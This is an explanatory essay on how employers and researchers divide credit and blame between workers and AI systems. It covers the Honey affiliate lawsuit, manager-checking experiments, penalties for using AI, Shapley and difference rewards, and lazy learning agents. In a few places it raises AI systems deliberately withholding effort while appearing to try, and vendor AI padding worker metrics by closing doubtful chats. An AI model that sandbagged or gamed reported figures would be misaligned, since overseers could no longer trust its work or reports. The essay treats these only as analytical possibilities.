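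A dispute over Honey, PayPal's browser extension for finding discount codes, concerns the same moment just before a sale. Online creators earn commission when a follower buys through their link, but the commission goes to whoever set the last tracking cookie before checkout. Industry rules therefore require extensions to "stand down" if somebody else has already referred the customer. According to PPC Land, creators suing PayPal allege that Honey followed this rule when the browser seemed to belong to a tester but often ignored it for ordinary shoppers. Honey allegedly treated a past visit to an affiliate network's website as one sign of a tester. PayPal said that the code predated its purchase of Honey and appeared to affect less than 0.1% of traffic. In *Awin Group Statement on Honey Investigation and Remediation Path* (Ross), Awin, one of the networks that pass on commissions, confirmed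 breaches of its policies.

The lawsuit also complicates the claim that last-touch credit is hard to dispute. A judge dismissed an earlier version of the creators' complaint in November 2025 because it hadn't established that their contracts entitled them to the commissions for customers they had brought in, Bloomberg Government's *PayPal’s Honey Sheds Influencers’ Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025) reported. The creators filed a new version with the terms of actual contracts, and in June 2026 the judge let every claim proceed, without deciding whether PayPal was liable.

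Enforcement has been mild so far. Rakuten's advertising network expelled Honey in January 2026 and readmitted it by May, after Honey adopted open-source software that determines when an extension should stand down. The networks earn money from the publishers they police, as PPC Land points out.

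## The case for giving credit and responsibility only to people

Rakuten's advertising network could punish Honey by expelling it, because Honey's owner, PayPal, had commissions and a reputation to lose. An AI system has nothing comparable to lose. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) asked a manager whose fault an AI system's mistake would be. "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI", the manager replied, giving a low performance review and a withheld bonus as examples of penalties. A developer can retrain a model that makes mistakes, but retraining doesn't compensate a customer, and somebody still has to answer for the damage.

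A people-only rule treats the AI system as a tool, so the support worker gets credit for all 100 solved cases and responsibility for the ones that go wrong. The main argument for this rule is that a person who is responsible for the outcome has a reason to check the work. In Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026), Wiles gives the example of an email drafted with ChatGPT, which she would probably read before sending because her name is at the bottom.

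The rule also avoids the problem in Holmström's theorem when a desk has only one worker, because that worker doesn't have to share the extra money with anyone. If the worker keeps whatever the desk earns after a fixed charge for the software, the worker receives the full value of any extra effort. The drawback is that the vendor gains nothing directly from improving the software.

### When naming one person works

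Teams often include several people as well as an AI system, and management books advise making one person responsible. *Sharing the Fame but Taking the Blame* (Li and Schnedler, 2024, later accepted by *Management Science*) examines when this advice is sound. In its model, a project succeeds only if at least two people contribute. The manager sees whether it succeeded, but not who did what, and decides who gets a promised bonus. Members get the chance to take charge one at a time, in random order. Whoever takes charge contributes first and asks the others for help, which they give because they don't want to let a colleague down.

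Holmström's outsider could withhold everyone's bonus after a failure. Li and Schnedler instead assume a manager who dislikes punishing people who weren't responsible. Someone who helped cause a failure is responsible only if they could reasonably have been expected to prevent it. In their example, Linda prepares a report in the morning and leaves Robert to submit it while she sees an important client. If Robert goes home early without submitting it, either of them could have prevented the failure, but only Robert could reasonably have been expected to.

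Let b be a member's bonus, κ the cost to the manager of punishing an innocent person, and p the probability that this member was really responsible. Withholding the bonus saves b and costs κ(1 − p) on average, so the manager does it only if

p > 1 − b/κ

With a bonus of $100 and a κ of $250, the manager has to be more than 60% sure.

If the whole team is responsible, the manager can never be that sure. Only the last member to pass up the chance to take charge causes the failure, because until then somebody else can still step in. The manager doesn't know who was last. In a team of two, p is at most 1/2 for each member, so withholding a bonus would save $100 and cost $125. The manager therefore pays both members, and because they foresee this, they do nothing. Li and Schnedler call this reputation free riding. It happens even though the members can see what the others do and have no trouble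 coordinating.

Naming one person solves the problem only if the manager can't punish anyone else. The other members' bonuses are then safe, so they have no reason to take charge, though they still help when asked. If the project fails, the manager can be certain that the named person didn't take charge and would withhold that person's bonus, so the named person does take charge. If the manager could also punish the others, any of them might have been expected to step in, and the manager would again be unable to tell who was at fault.

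The model does not include an AI system, but its logic carries over in part. An AI system has no bonus to lose, so only the other people involved, such as the supervisor who decides which chats go to the AI system, would need explicit protection from punishment. Li and Schnedler show that a team member who alone can get help from the rest is responsible anyway, so a worker who is the only person able to direct an AI assistant hardly needs to be named as responsible. Naming someone matters more when several people can each start or correct the same AI agent.

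Unpredictable errors could stop the solution from working. If half of all failures came from model errors that the named worker couldn't have caught, the manager would be only 50% sure the worker was responsible, and would pay the bonus after every failure. Li and Schnedler note that their result still holds with some randomness, if the manager accepts occasionally blaming the wrong person.

The model also gives less support to reserving credit for people than to reserving responsibility for them. In the model, one person takes the blame for failure, but everyone whose contribution was essential shares the credit for success. By that standard, an AI system whose contribution was essential would deserve some credit too.

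### Calling the AI system an employee

Some companies are moving in the opposite direction. Wiles and colleagues interviewed an executive at a logistics company whose AI agent has a job description and performance targets. Of the 1,261 finance and human resources managers they also surveyed, 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

To find out whether this affects checking, they gave managers 20 minutes to review five documents containing deliberate errors. All the managers got the same documents, but each read one of three randomly assigned descriptions of how they were drafted. In the first, the manager had used an AI tool to draft them. In the other two, the author was an employee who reported to the manager, either an AI called ALEX-3 or a human called Alex. The analysis covers 813 managers.

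Across the whole sample, calling the AI system an employee had no statistically significant effect on any main outcome. The effect appeared only in organisations that already had AI agents on their charts. Adding the estimated effects to the averages for the AI tool gives these figures:

| AI agents on the chart? | Described author | Errors caught | Paid for a second review | Responsibility managers took, out of 100 |
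|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | AI tool | 42% | 45% | 62 |
| No | AI employee | 44% | 42% | 62 |
| No | Human employee | 41% | 48% | 56 |
| Yes | AI tool | 37% | 50% | 51 |
| Yes | AI employee | 30% | 72% | 42 |
| Yes | Human employee | 42% | 36% | 57 |

In the organisations with AI agents on their charts, the F1 score, which also counts false alarms, fell from 0.44 for the AI tool to about 0.37 for the AI employee, a 16% drop. Managers also assigned about 8 points more of the responsibility to the AI system. The extra requests for review were often sensible, although Wiles describes them as passing the job on to somebody else. The experiment rewarded managers for requesting a second review if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them if they had caught most. The typical manager in this group had missed well over half.

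The finding rests on only about 60 people per description, if 23% of those who finished came from such organisations. The drop in accuracy and the rise in second reviews are statistically firmer than the shift in responsibility, which is significant only at the 10% level. Organisations also chose whether to put AI agents on their charts, though differences in industry, size and managers' own use of AI didn't explain the pattern. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, an article by members of the same team, summarises Kropp, Bedard and colleagues (2026) and reports that managers caught 18% fewer errors, but doesn't mention that this applies to a minority of them.

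The experiment supports one argument for a people-only rule, that giving an AI system the status of a colleague can make people check work less carefully. It doesn't test whether naming a person helps, because every manager had to sign off on the documents however the AI system was described.

### Do people feel more responsible beside an AI system?

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems to find the reverse. In the first study, 302 people imagined processing bank loans with either an AI system or a colleague. In this scenario, an audit then found that their team had discriminated against applicants, with no indication of who was at fault. Participants paired with an AI system rated their own responsibility at an average of 47.81 out of 100, compared with 40.81 for those paired with a colleague.

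Three further studies, which brought the total to 1,801 people, found larger gaps of about 9 to 14 points. The gap was similar for a trivial filing error and for falsified financial information, and it appeared both when participants judged themselves and when they judged somebody else. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it partly to participants seeing the AI system as less free to choose its actions than a human colleague. This difference in perceived autonomy accounted for a little under half of the gap in the study that measured it. Participants' ratings of the AI system's mental abilities didn't explain the gap.

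The two sets of findings mostly concern different questions, because Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one, while Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool. But the experiment by Wiles and colleagues also included a human employee, which allows a closer comparison. In organisations without AI agents on their charts, managers took about 6 points more responsibility for the AI employee's work than for the human employee's, close to the 7 points in the first loan study. In organisations with AI agents on their charts, managers took about 15 points less responsibility for the AI employee's work than for the human employee's.

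Nyilasy and colleagues suggested that their effect might reverse if an AI system appeared to have broad delegated authority. A place on the organization chart, with a job title and assigned duties, conveys that kind of authority. The subgroup estimates are rough, and the managers could also assign responsibility to their team or their leadership, so this reconciliation is plausible but not established. Still, it gives an employer who wants people to feel responsible a reason to keep calling the AI system a tool.

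Feeling responsible also doesn't mean a person will check, and Nyilasy and colleagues recorded only what people said about imagined cases. Even a person who bears the consequences may have good reason not to check, as *Delegation and Verification under AI* shows with a model of workers judged on outcomes. Suppose checking a refund takes effort the worker values at $2 and always catches a mistake, while a missed mistake costs the worker $30 in bonus and the desk $100. If the AI system gets 10% of refunds wrong, skipping a check costs the worker $3 on average, so the worker checks and no mistakes get through. If the system improves and gets only 5% wrong, skipping a check costs the worker $1.50 on average, so the worker stops checking. Then 5% of refunds go out wrong, at an average cost to the desk of $5 per refund.

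### The penalty for using AI

In experiments, evaluators give workers a good deal less credit for using AI, which they shouldn't do if AI is only a tool. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Penalization Effect*, ran 11 studies with 3,846 people. Two of the studies involved real money. In one, 140 people acting as managers each divided a $1 bonus among four workers who had written social media posts. The researchers randomly labelled two of the workers as AI users. Those two received $0.35 between them, and the other two received $0.65. In the other study, each manager saw one worker and could award up to $5. The average was $2.28 if the manager believed the worker had used AI and $3.27 otherwise.

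In a hypothetical version, people offered a graphic designer $49 for working alone, $35 for working with an AI system and $54 for working with another designer, so the managers weren't simply objecting to help. Participants told Kim and colleagues that AI users deserved less credit, which statistically explained part of the lower pay. That part of the penalty was about $17 when an employment contract fixed the bonus and $27 when the bonus was only customary.

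These evaluators are in effect dividing the result between the person and the AI system, and the employer keeps the AI system's part. Some reduction in pay might be fair if the work took less effort, but the labels were random, so people lost money for help they may not have had.

Evaluators also think less of people who use AI. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) found in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* that reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower for identical code when they believed the engineer had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024) found in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* that people rated AI users as lazier, less diligent and less competent than employees who had other kinds of help or none. In a hiring task, evaluators who didn't use AI were less likely to hire people who did.

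The social penalty for using AI depends on the task and the evaluator. According to PsyPost's *People who use AI may pay a social price*, the penalty disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI, and frequent AI users were less inclined to see other users as lazy. It may also fade as AI use becomes universal. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that colleagues then learn less about a person from whether they use AI and react more to the results.

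Workers who expect the penalty may use AI less, and their employer may get worse work as a result. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. The best would be invited back at double the pay, on an evaluator's advice. The evaluator saw only final accuracy for some freelancers, and for the rest also saw how often they had switched to the AI system's answer. The second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first, and their accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. They switched less even though Almog had told them that the evaluator was instructed to judge only how accurate they would be on the same AI-assisted task.

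Their fear was justified. Almog later rehired some of the freelancers to evaluate one another and paid them according to how accurate their chosen partner was. The evaluators still penalised three extra uses of an AI recommendation slightly more than one wrong answer.

Almog's private condition resembles a people-only rule because the evaluator credited the worker with the final result, however the worker reached it. The team did better under this condition. So the penalties suggest that evaluators won't follow the rule once they know a worker used AI, more than they suggest a flaw in the rule itself.

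### Hidden help and misplaced blame

Hiding AI use protects workers from the penalty, but it also lets them take credit for work they didn't do. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work, using a language model to classify them and two people to check a sample. One software developer had let AI do all the work while appearing to lead the project. About 38% of the interviews touched on colleagues being unable to tell how much work an output had taken. Interviewees created or allowed this confusion in 82.4% of those cases and tried to prevent it in only 5.5%. They took more care to ensure they could stand behind the content, for instance by checking citations.

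Freelancers have another reason to keep quiet, since *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) points out that their next job depends on public reviews and platform scores. A people-only rule doesn't expose a developer who contributed little, because it doesn't require people to say how much of the work the AI system did.

The rule also makes workers hard to compare. Suppose one worker could solve 40 cases a week alone and solves 100 with a new AI system, while a colleague could solve 50 alone but solves only 90 with an older system. The first worker gets more credit, although the difference may come entirely from the software. Comparisons are fair only between people with similar tools and similar cases.

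Blame can be just as misplaced. A people-only rule would blame the low ratings after Alibaba's emotional handovers entirely on the workers who took over. Participants in the loan studies had also done nothing wrong in the scenarios, but they accepted more responsibility when their partner was an AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues warn that employers may blame such workers unfairly and learn the wrong lessons from failures.

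Li and Schnedler's model suggests that a threat of unfair blame is also ineffective when the manager is too conscientious to carry it out. The person named as responsible therefore needs some control over the outcome. At the support desk, that might be the supervisor who decides which chats the AI system may handle and when it must hand them over, rather than whichever worker takes over the chat with an angry customer.

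### What employers now reward

Employers are already changing their appraisals, though the available figures come from a survey commissioned by monday.com, which sells work software. AsiaOne's *Performance appraisals* (2026) reports that 63% of the 200 directors and senior managers surveyed in Singapore said it had become harder to judge an employee's original contribution, and 87% had adjusted how they evaluate staff. Among those who had made changes, 79% now placed more value on how well employees prompt AI, 75% rewarded how often they use it, and 63% gave more weight to critical thinking.

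Workers may therefore lose standing with one evaluator for using AI even though their appraisal form rewards it. Rewarding how often people use AI is hard to defend under any of the credit rules, since workers can raise the count by using it where it doesn't help. Chris Jordan of monday.com says that this practice makes adoption look healthy while leaving managers with more output to check. Jordan recommends making one person accountable for each AI agent and appraising people on their decisions, such as framing the problem or challenging a weak answer. That would keep credit with people and distinguish those who exercised judgement from those who forwarded a draft. It would also require the kind of record that monday.com's software could keep.

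### The vendor and the model still have incentives

Denying an AI system formal credit removes only its standing. The vendor still earns money, and the developer still trains the model on some measure of success.

If the desk pays a fixed subscription, the vendor can still gain by cutting its computing costs, but it also needs the desk to renew. If workers influence the renewal, the vendor also benefits from making their figures look good, for example by closing doubtful chats that count towards a worker's total. If the desk pays $0.99 per outcome, the vendor has all the incentives of Fin's contract, regardless of the appraisal form's rules on tools.

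The checking that this rule encourages can make training go wrong. Suppose the AI system proposes a refund to the wrong customer and a careful worker corrects it before it goes out. The desk records a solved case. If the developer trains the model on solved cases, training reinforces everything in the chat, including the mistaken proposal. If the worker misses the mistake and the only consequence is a worse appraisal, the model learns nothing from it. To improve the model, the developer needs a record of what the AI system proposed before anyone corrected it. Almog's experiment suggests that whoever decides the worker's pay should not see that record.

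## Can anyone tell who contributed what?

Two of the five rules, the difference reward and the Shapley value, require more than a complete record of what the AI system proposed and what the worker changed. They also depend on results that never happened, such as the number of cases the worker would have solved without the AI system. Somebody has to estimate those results, which costs money and introduces errors.

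### How many teams to try

Difference rewards require the full team's result, plus one result for each member's absence. The exact Shapley value requires a result for every subset of the team, and n members form 2^n subsets, counting the empty one:

| Members | Results needed for difference rewards | Results needed for exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 |

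Luck affects each result, so one run per subset is rarely enough. If a run costs $1 and each result is an average of 20 runs, assessing a team of ten on a single task costs $220 by difference reward and $20,480 by Shapley value.

The usual way to save money is to sample the orders in which members could join. The trainer draws a random order, adds the members one at a time, records how much each one raises the result, and averages each member's contribution over many orders. If a member's contribution varies between orders with a standard deviation of 10 cases, its average has a standard error of 2 cases over 25 orders and 1 case over 100 orders. With ten members, 100 orders require up to 1,000 results, almost as many as the exact calculation. With 20 members, they require at most 2,000, while the exact calculation requires more than a million.

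*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) estimates how much each step of an AI agent's run contributed to a failure. It reduces sampling error by pairing every random order with its reverse, so whoever joins early in one joins late in the other. At the support desk, a single pair gives the exact answer because it covers both possible orders, with the person adding 40 cases in one and 70 in the other. The method avoids the popular shortcut of cutting an order short, which can skip a decisive late step.

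Another way to reduce the work is to predict results instead of running the team. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) has a network predict the value of situations that didn't occur, and in practice samples only one coalition per attempt. Errors in the network's predictions can bias the credit, unless the method relies entirely on the rewards that followed. Using one coalition makes the credit for any single attempt very noisy. This noise matters less in training, which averages over thousands of attempts, than in setting an annual bonus.

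### Deleting a member from a finished run

Deleting a member's work from a finished run and scoring what remains takes even less effort, but it can make the member look either useless or indispensable. Suppose the AI system identifies a faulty setting, and the worker writes instructions for fixing it. If the desk then deletes the AI system's messages, the instructions remain, so the AI system seems to have added nothing. Now suppose the AI system looks up an order number that the worker could have found in ten seconds. Without the number, the worker's reply is useless, so the AI system seems to deserve credit for the whole case. In a fresh run without the AI system, the worker might have missed the setting but would have looked up the number.

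Letting the teammates continue from the point of deletion solves part of the problem. But Chen and colleagues point out that deleting an agent changes the input of every later agent that would have read its message. This shifts the credit of all the messages the agent might have sent at that point by the same amount, so their ranking is still correct. The shift differs between agents, though, so it can distort comparisons between them. There is no error for an agent whose message no other agent would have read.

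Rerunning a task from one step also changes the luck in every later step. Suppose an AI agent fails at a task in which step 2 is harmless and step 4 is a gamble that goes wrong half the time. Half the runs succeed whether the trainer reruns the task from step 4 or from step 2, because starting from step 2 reruns step 4 too. Judged by these reruns, both steps raised the chance of failure by 50 percentage points. *Causal Agent Replay* uses the Shapley value to separate such steps. It compares runs that keep a step with runs that rerun it, treating the other steps the same way in both. Changing step 2 then makes no difference, whether step 4 is kept or rerun, so step 4 gets all 50 points.

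Nobody can rerun a person, so researchers have to compare groups of people who work in different teams.

### The Procter & Gamble experiment

*The Cybernetic Teammate*, published in 2026, reports an experiment that measured all the combinations needed for one small team. Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing solutions to real business problems. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Expert evaluators scored the 550 solutions for quality without knowing who had produced them.

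The scores below are in standard deviations above the average for a person working alone without AI:

| Who worked | Solutions | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 |
| Two people | 115 | 0.245 |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.373 |
| Two people with AI | 126 | 0.392 |

No AI system worked without a person, so we can't use the experiment to divide the whole result, only the gain of 0.392 from adding the AI system and the second person. The AI system adds 0.373 if it joins first and 0.392 − 0.245 = 0.147 if it joins after the second person. The second person adds 0.245 if they join first and 0.392 − 0.373 = 0.019 if they join after the AI system.

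| | Added when joining first | Difference reward (added when joining last) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.373 | 0.147 | 0.260 |
| Second person | 0.245 | 0.019 | 0.132 |
| Total | 0.618 | 0.166 | 0.392 |

The difference rewards leave more than half of the gain uncredited because the two newcomers, the AI system and the second person, are partly substitutes. Of the total gain, 0.226 is improvement that either could have supplied alone. If one is removed, the other still provides that part, so neither difference reward includes it. The first column counts it twice, and the Shapley value gives each newcomer half of it.

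The difference rewards are too imprecise to show that the second person was hardly worth inviting. The AI system's difference reward isn't statistically distinguishable from zero (p = 0.242). Based on the published standard errors, its 95% range is roughly −0.1 to 0.4, and the second person's is −0.2 to 0.2. The Shapley values are more precise because each uses all four groups. Their ranges are about 0.1 to 0.4 for the AI system and just below 0 to 0.3 for the second person. The overlap of 0.226 has a standard error of about 0.17, so the two may not be substitutes. The session doesn't settle which newcomer contributed more, though the researchers estimate that one this size costs more than a million dollars.

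The answer also depends on what counts as the result. Procter & Gamble cared most about exceptional ideas. A person alone had a 5.8% chance of producing a solution in the top tenth. A second person raised this by 3.7 percentage points, the AI system by 1.9, and both together by 9.2. The difference rewards are now 7.3 points for the second person and 5.5 for the AI system. Their sum is more than the 9.2-point gain, as it is at the support desk. The Shapley values are 5.5 points for the second person and 3.7 for the AI system. By this measure the second person contributed more than the AI system, although these differences are uncertain too.

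A one-day task leaves out much of what colleagues contribute. Most pairs were strangers who met online, and they worked only on the first stage of product development. Nobody had to rework the idea for months, persuade other departments to adopt it or train a successor. The estimate of the AI system's contribution may also be too low, because participants had little experience of prompting and the tool wasn't designed for groups. The scores measure quality without subtracting the cost of a second person's working day.

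### Equal, difference and Shapley credit compared

Among AI agents, researchers can at least apply several credit methods to the same work. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with teams of three specialist GPT-5 agents that diagnosed rare diseases. Although the title mentions reinforcement learning, no model's parameters changed. The researchers gave credit for each statement in the discussions of 30 cases, turned the quarter with the most credit into short written advice, and let the agents look up that advice in later cases. A better credit method should therefore select better advice.

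A judge model first scored every statement. The statement's final credit combined that score with a share of the team's success, with later rounds of discussion getting more than earlier ones. The three methods divided each round's share among the specialists differently. The basic method, which Hu and colleagues call naive averaging, is closest to equal credit, though their formula weights the shares by the judge's scores. The second used difference rewards, calculated for instance by replacing a specialist's statement with an empty one. The third estimated Shapley values from a limited number of sampled orders.

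The table shows how often the correct disease appeared among the team's top one, three, five or ten suggestions:

| Credit method | Top 1 | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 39% | 51% | 61% | 75% |
| Difference | 40% | 53% | 61% | 74% |
| Shapley | 35% | 49% | 59% | 75% |

Shapley credit did worst on the most precise measure, how often the team put the correct disease first. A comparable team without any advice also did this in 35% of cases, so the advice chosen by Shapley credit didn't improve that result. The advice did help with the longer list, where the team without advice reached only 70%.

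Hu and colleagues think the averaging is the cause. A statement such as a reminder to integrate colleagues' comments helps a little in almost any subset of the team, so it keeps earning credit. A decisive diagnostic argument may matter only in certain subsets, so averaging over all of them dilutes its credit. The Shapley estimates were also noisier because the researchers sampled few orders. Difference rewards needed only one extra result per specialist and concentrated credit more sharply. Hu and colleagues recommend them as the default, and Shapley values when fairness matters most and resources allow.

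Difference rewards beat the naive method by one or two points, which could be chance. Shapley's deficit in first place is larger, but it comes from one set of 30 cases, and a different sample might have produced different advice. The test measures whether credit picks out useful advice, not whether the credit is accurate. Those reminders may have deserved their shares and still have been poor advice to repeat. No agent had a chance to respond to its credit, so the comparison provides no evidence about incentives.

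### People and language models as judges

Most workplaces don't run any of these calculations, and somebody simply judges who did what. Their judgement can vary even when they know exactly what each member contributed. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 knowledge workers at IBM to imagine writing a document with a partner. About half read that the partner was an AI system, and the rest that it was a colleague. They rated how much authorship the partner deserved for various contributions, on a scale from −3 (none) to +3 (sole authorship), with 0 for equal authorship:

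| Partner's contribution | AI system | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes about half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes all the text on request | 2.05 | 2.70 |

The AI system got significantly less credit than a colleague for 11 of the 17 contributions that involved any help. The gap for new ideas wasn't significant. An AI system that wrote the complete text without being asked got slightly more credit than a colleague who did the same, though that difference could be due to chance. Respondents rated imaginary documents with themselves as co-author, which may explain why even a colleague who wrote half got slightly less than equal credit.

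The respondents claimed more authorship when their partner was an AI system, but the evaluators in Kim and colleagues' bonus experiments paid people less for work done with AI. A worker and a manager can therefore disagree about what the worker is owed even when they agree on every fact about a document.

Language models used as judges seem to apply a different standard from people. In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues used a fictional game show in which two contestants try to lift a box. Each contestant has a strength (the most force they can exert) and an effort (the fraction of that strength they use). They succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box. The researchers gave 55 such scenarios to three OpenAI models from 2024 (GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini) and compared the models'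 answers with people's answers from earlier studies.

Suppose one contestant has a strength of 8 and uses half of it, while the other has a strength of 4 and uses all of it. Both exert a force of 4. The models gave such contestants similar credit and similar bonuses. People gave more to the weaker one, who had tried harder. When people assigned credit and blame, they also considered whether the contestants could have changed the outcome by trying more or less. This resembles a difference reward whose baseline is a different level of effort rather than the contestant's absence.

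Checking whether a model agrees with people can miss this. GPT-4's credit scores after successes correlated at 0.90 with people's, because contestants who try harder often exert more force too. Its blame scores after failures correlated at only 0.46. Newer models may judge differently. If they don't, an appraisal by a language model would favour the worker with more output over the one who did more with a weaker tool or harder cases.

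Contributions are even harder to judge when a result follows from a series of decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, analysed 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. Once a minute, the player divided five aircraft between defence and attack, with one AI adviser for each. Players could see a running score, but each result depended on up to seven minutes of linked decisions.

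The timing of defence mattered most. Players scored best when they sent defending aircraft late and gradually, but the defence adviser recommended sending them at once and in groups. After a bad game, many players kept the same defensive strategy and delayed their attack instead, which had less effect on the score. They did this much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh interpret this as blaming the wrong adviser. The sample is small, and they infer blame from what players changed, so some players may have delayed their attack out of caution. Either way, the change mostly failed to address the cause of the loss. A support manager who sees only the week's total of solved cases has even less information about who contributed what.

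### When observers' beliefs set the credit

Credit based on beliefs can distort effort even if the beliefs are correct. *Regulating Spillovers in Teamwork* (Ozerturk and Yildirim, 2024) models two team members who work towards a success worth 1. Outsiders see whether the team succeeds and know how able each member is, but can't see how hard anyone works. They divide the credit according to what they believe each member contributed.

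Member i has ability a_i and chooses effort x_i, at a cost of x_i²/(2a_i). Each member's work also helps the other. The spillover rate β, which is above 0 and at most 1, is the fraction of a member's effort that adds to the teammate's contribution:

y_i = x_i + βx_j

The probability of success is y₁ + y₂ = (1 + β)(x₁ + x₂), and member i's credit is

q_i = y_i / (y₁ + y₂) = β/(1 + β) + [(1 − β)/(1 + β)] × x_i/(x₁ + x₂)

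The first term is a fixed amount that both members get. The second depends on each member's share of the effort, and it shrinks as spillovers grow, because outsiders then see both contributions as nearly equal.

Working harder in secret can't change a member's credit, since outsiders don't see it. It only makes success more likely, and the member gets a fraction q_i of that benefit. Members therefore choose

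x_i = (1 + β) × q_i × a_i

In equilibrium, the efforts that outsiders assume are the efforts that members choose. The best fixed division of the credit, if someone could commit to it in advance, would be in proportion to ability. Suppose the abilities are 0.3 and 0.1, so that the abler member should get 75%. Solving the equations gives:

| Spillover rate β | Abler member's credit | Abler member's effort (best) | Other member's effort (best) |
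|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.293 (0.236) | 0.007 (0.026) |
| 0.23 | 75% | 0.277 (0.277) | 0.031 (0.031) |
| 0.80 | 53% | 0.286 (0.405) | 0.085 (0.045) |

When spillovers are low, everyone expects the more able member to do nearly all the work. The other member expects almost no credit and so does almost nothing, which confirms the expectation. When spillovers are high, credit is close to equal, and the more able member does too little. Credit based on beliefs happens to match the best division only at a spillover rate of about 0.23.

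The published version, *Who gets the credit?* (2025), concludes that an organisation may do better by restricting communication between teammates, even if communication is free. That advice seems risky for a team with an AI system, because a good handover is itself a spillover. The model counts spillovers only as extra output and leaves out what happens to a customer when the worker doesn't know what the AI system has already promised. Its account of the less able member may apply better to such a team, since a worker can expect little credit for a success, however hard they work, if colleagues assume that the AI system did everything.

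Concern about credit can also make people choose weaker partners. In one of Ozerturk and Yildirim's examples, a project's owner has an ability of 0.1, and the spillover rate is 0.15. With the most able partner available, at 0.21, the team would succeed 23% of the time, but the owner would get only 22% of the credit. The owner prefers a partner with an ability of 0.07 because the owner's share of the credit rises to 70%, even though the team then succeeds only 12% of the time.

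Making everyone's effort visible might not help. In an earlier model, *Credit Attribution and Collaborative Work* (2019), Ozerturk and Yildirim find that teammates compete when their efforts are public, because each can gain credit by outworking the other. The more able teammate gets more credit but may still prefer to keep effort hidden, since competing for credit takes extra effort.

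## Do AI systems stop contributing when reward is common?

Free riding saves effort, so it benefits an AI system only if effort is a burden to it. Economists disagree about whether it is. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025) model an employer deciding which workers to replace with AI and what to pay the rest. The AI system's effort costs as much as a worker's, but the employer bears the cost, and the AI system never shirks. They make these assumptions partly so that the temptation to shirk is the only difference between the two. They also cite other economists' observation that AI doesn't get sloppy when bored or tired and has no use for perks such as corporate jets.

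Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, by contrast, treat computing as a cost to the AI agent itself. They argue that a provider's wish to save money can carry over to its agents, either by design or because the agents absorb the provider's goals during training, and they cite evidence that models understand and respond to economic incentives. Their example, the change to Claude Code's effort settings, supports only the claim about design, because people at Anthropic chose those settings. The change doesn't show that the model had any interest in saving computing power.

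Computing costs money, but that expense affects a model's incentives only if its reward or instructions account for it. Suppose a support agent trains on a common reward of 1 for each solved case, minus 0.02 for writing a handover summary. If a summary raises the worker's chance of solving the case from 60% to 65%, it adds 0.05 to the expected reward, which exceeds the penalty, so training favours writing it. If the summary raises the chance only from 95% to 96%, writing it lowers the expected reward by 0.01 after the penalty, so training discourages it. This is sensible if the penalty reflects the real expense of a summary. If the designer sets the penalty too high, training will also discourage some summaries that are worth writing.

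An AI system may therefore contribute little because training gives it only a weak signal of how its work affects the shared reward, or because its effort is penalized. It might also deliberately withhold effort while appearing to do its best. Experiments provide good evidence for the first two explanations, but there is much less evidence of deliberate withholding in teams.

### How one learner discourages another

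Machine-learning researchers encountered lazy agents well before language models worked in teams. Suppose two game-playing agents share a score. Agent 1 has learned to collect 10 points a game, while agent 2 has learned nothing yet. When agent 2 tries to help, it gets in the way, and the score falls to 7. Both agents receive the 7, so agent 2 learns to keep still, although the pair might collect 20 with practice. Agent 2 becomes lazy even though there is no penalty for effort and it hasn't reasoned about its teammate.

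A difference reward would give agent 2 a clearer signal, but agent 2 would still learn to keep still. Agent 1 collects 10 points alone, so agent 2's difference reward is 0 for keeping still and −3 for a clumsy attempt.

Sunehag and colleagues introduced an early remedy, value-decomposition networks, in 2017. Each agent gets its own estimate of how much its next action will add to the team's future reward, based on what that agent can see, and the estimates add up to the team's total:

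Q_team = Q_1 + Q_2

Training compares only the sum with the shared score. Agent 1's network can learn to account for the 10 points because its own observations predict them. This leaves Agent 2's network freer to learn the effects of its own moves.

This works less well when rewards are rare or arrive late, according to Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork*. They instead had a language model judge each agent's moves separately. In one of their games, two agents do best if each presses a different switch to unlock a door. An agent that adapts to a partner that does little may end up doing all the work, so Lin and colleagues told the language model to assume that the partner would make the best move. Agents trained on these judgements learned faster and earned higher rewards than those trained with standard methods.

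### A planner that did all the work

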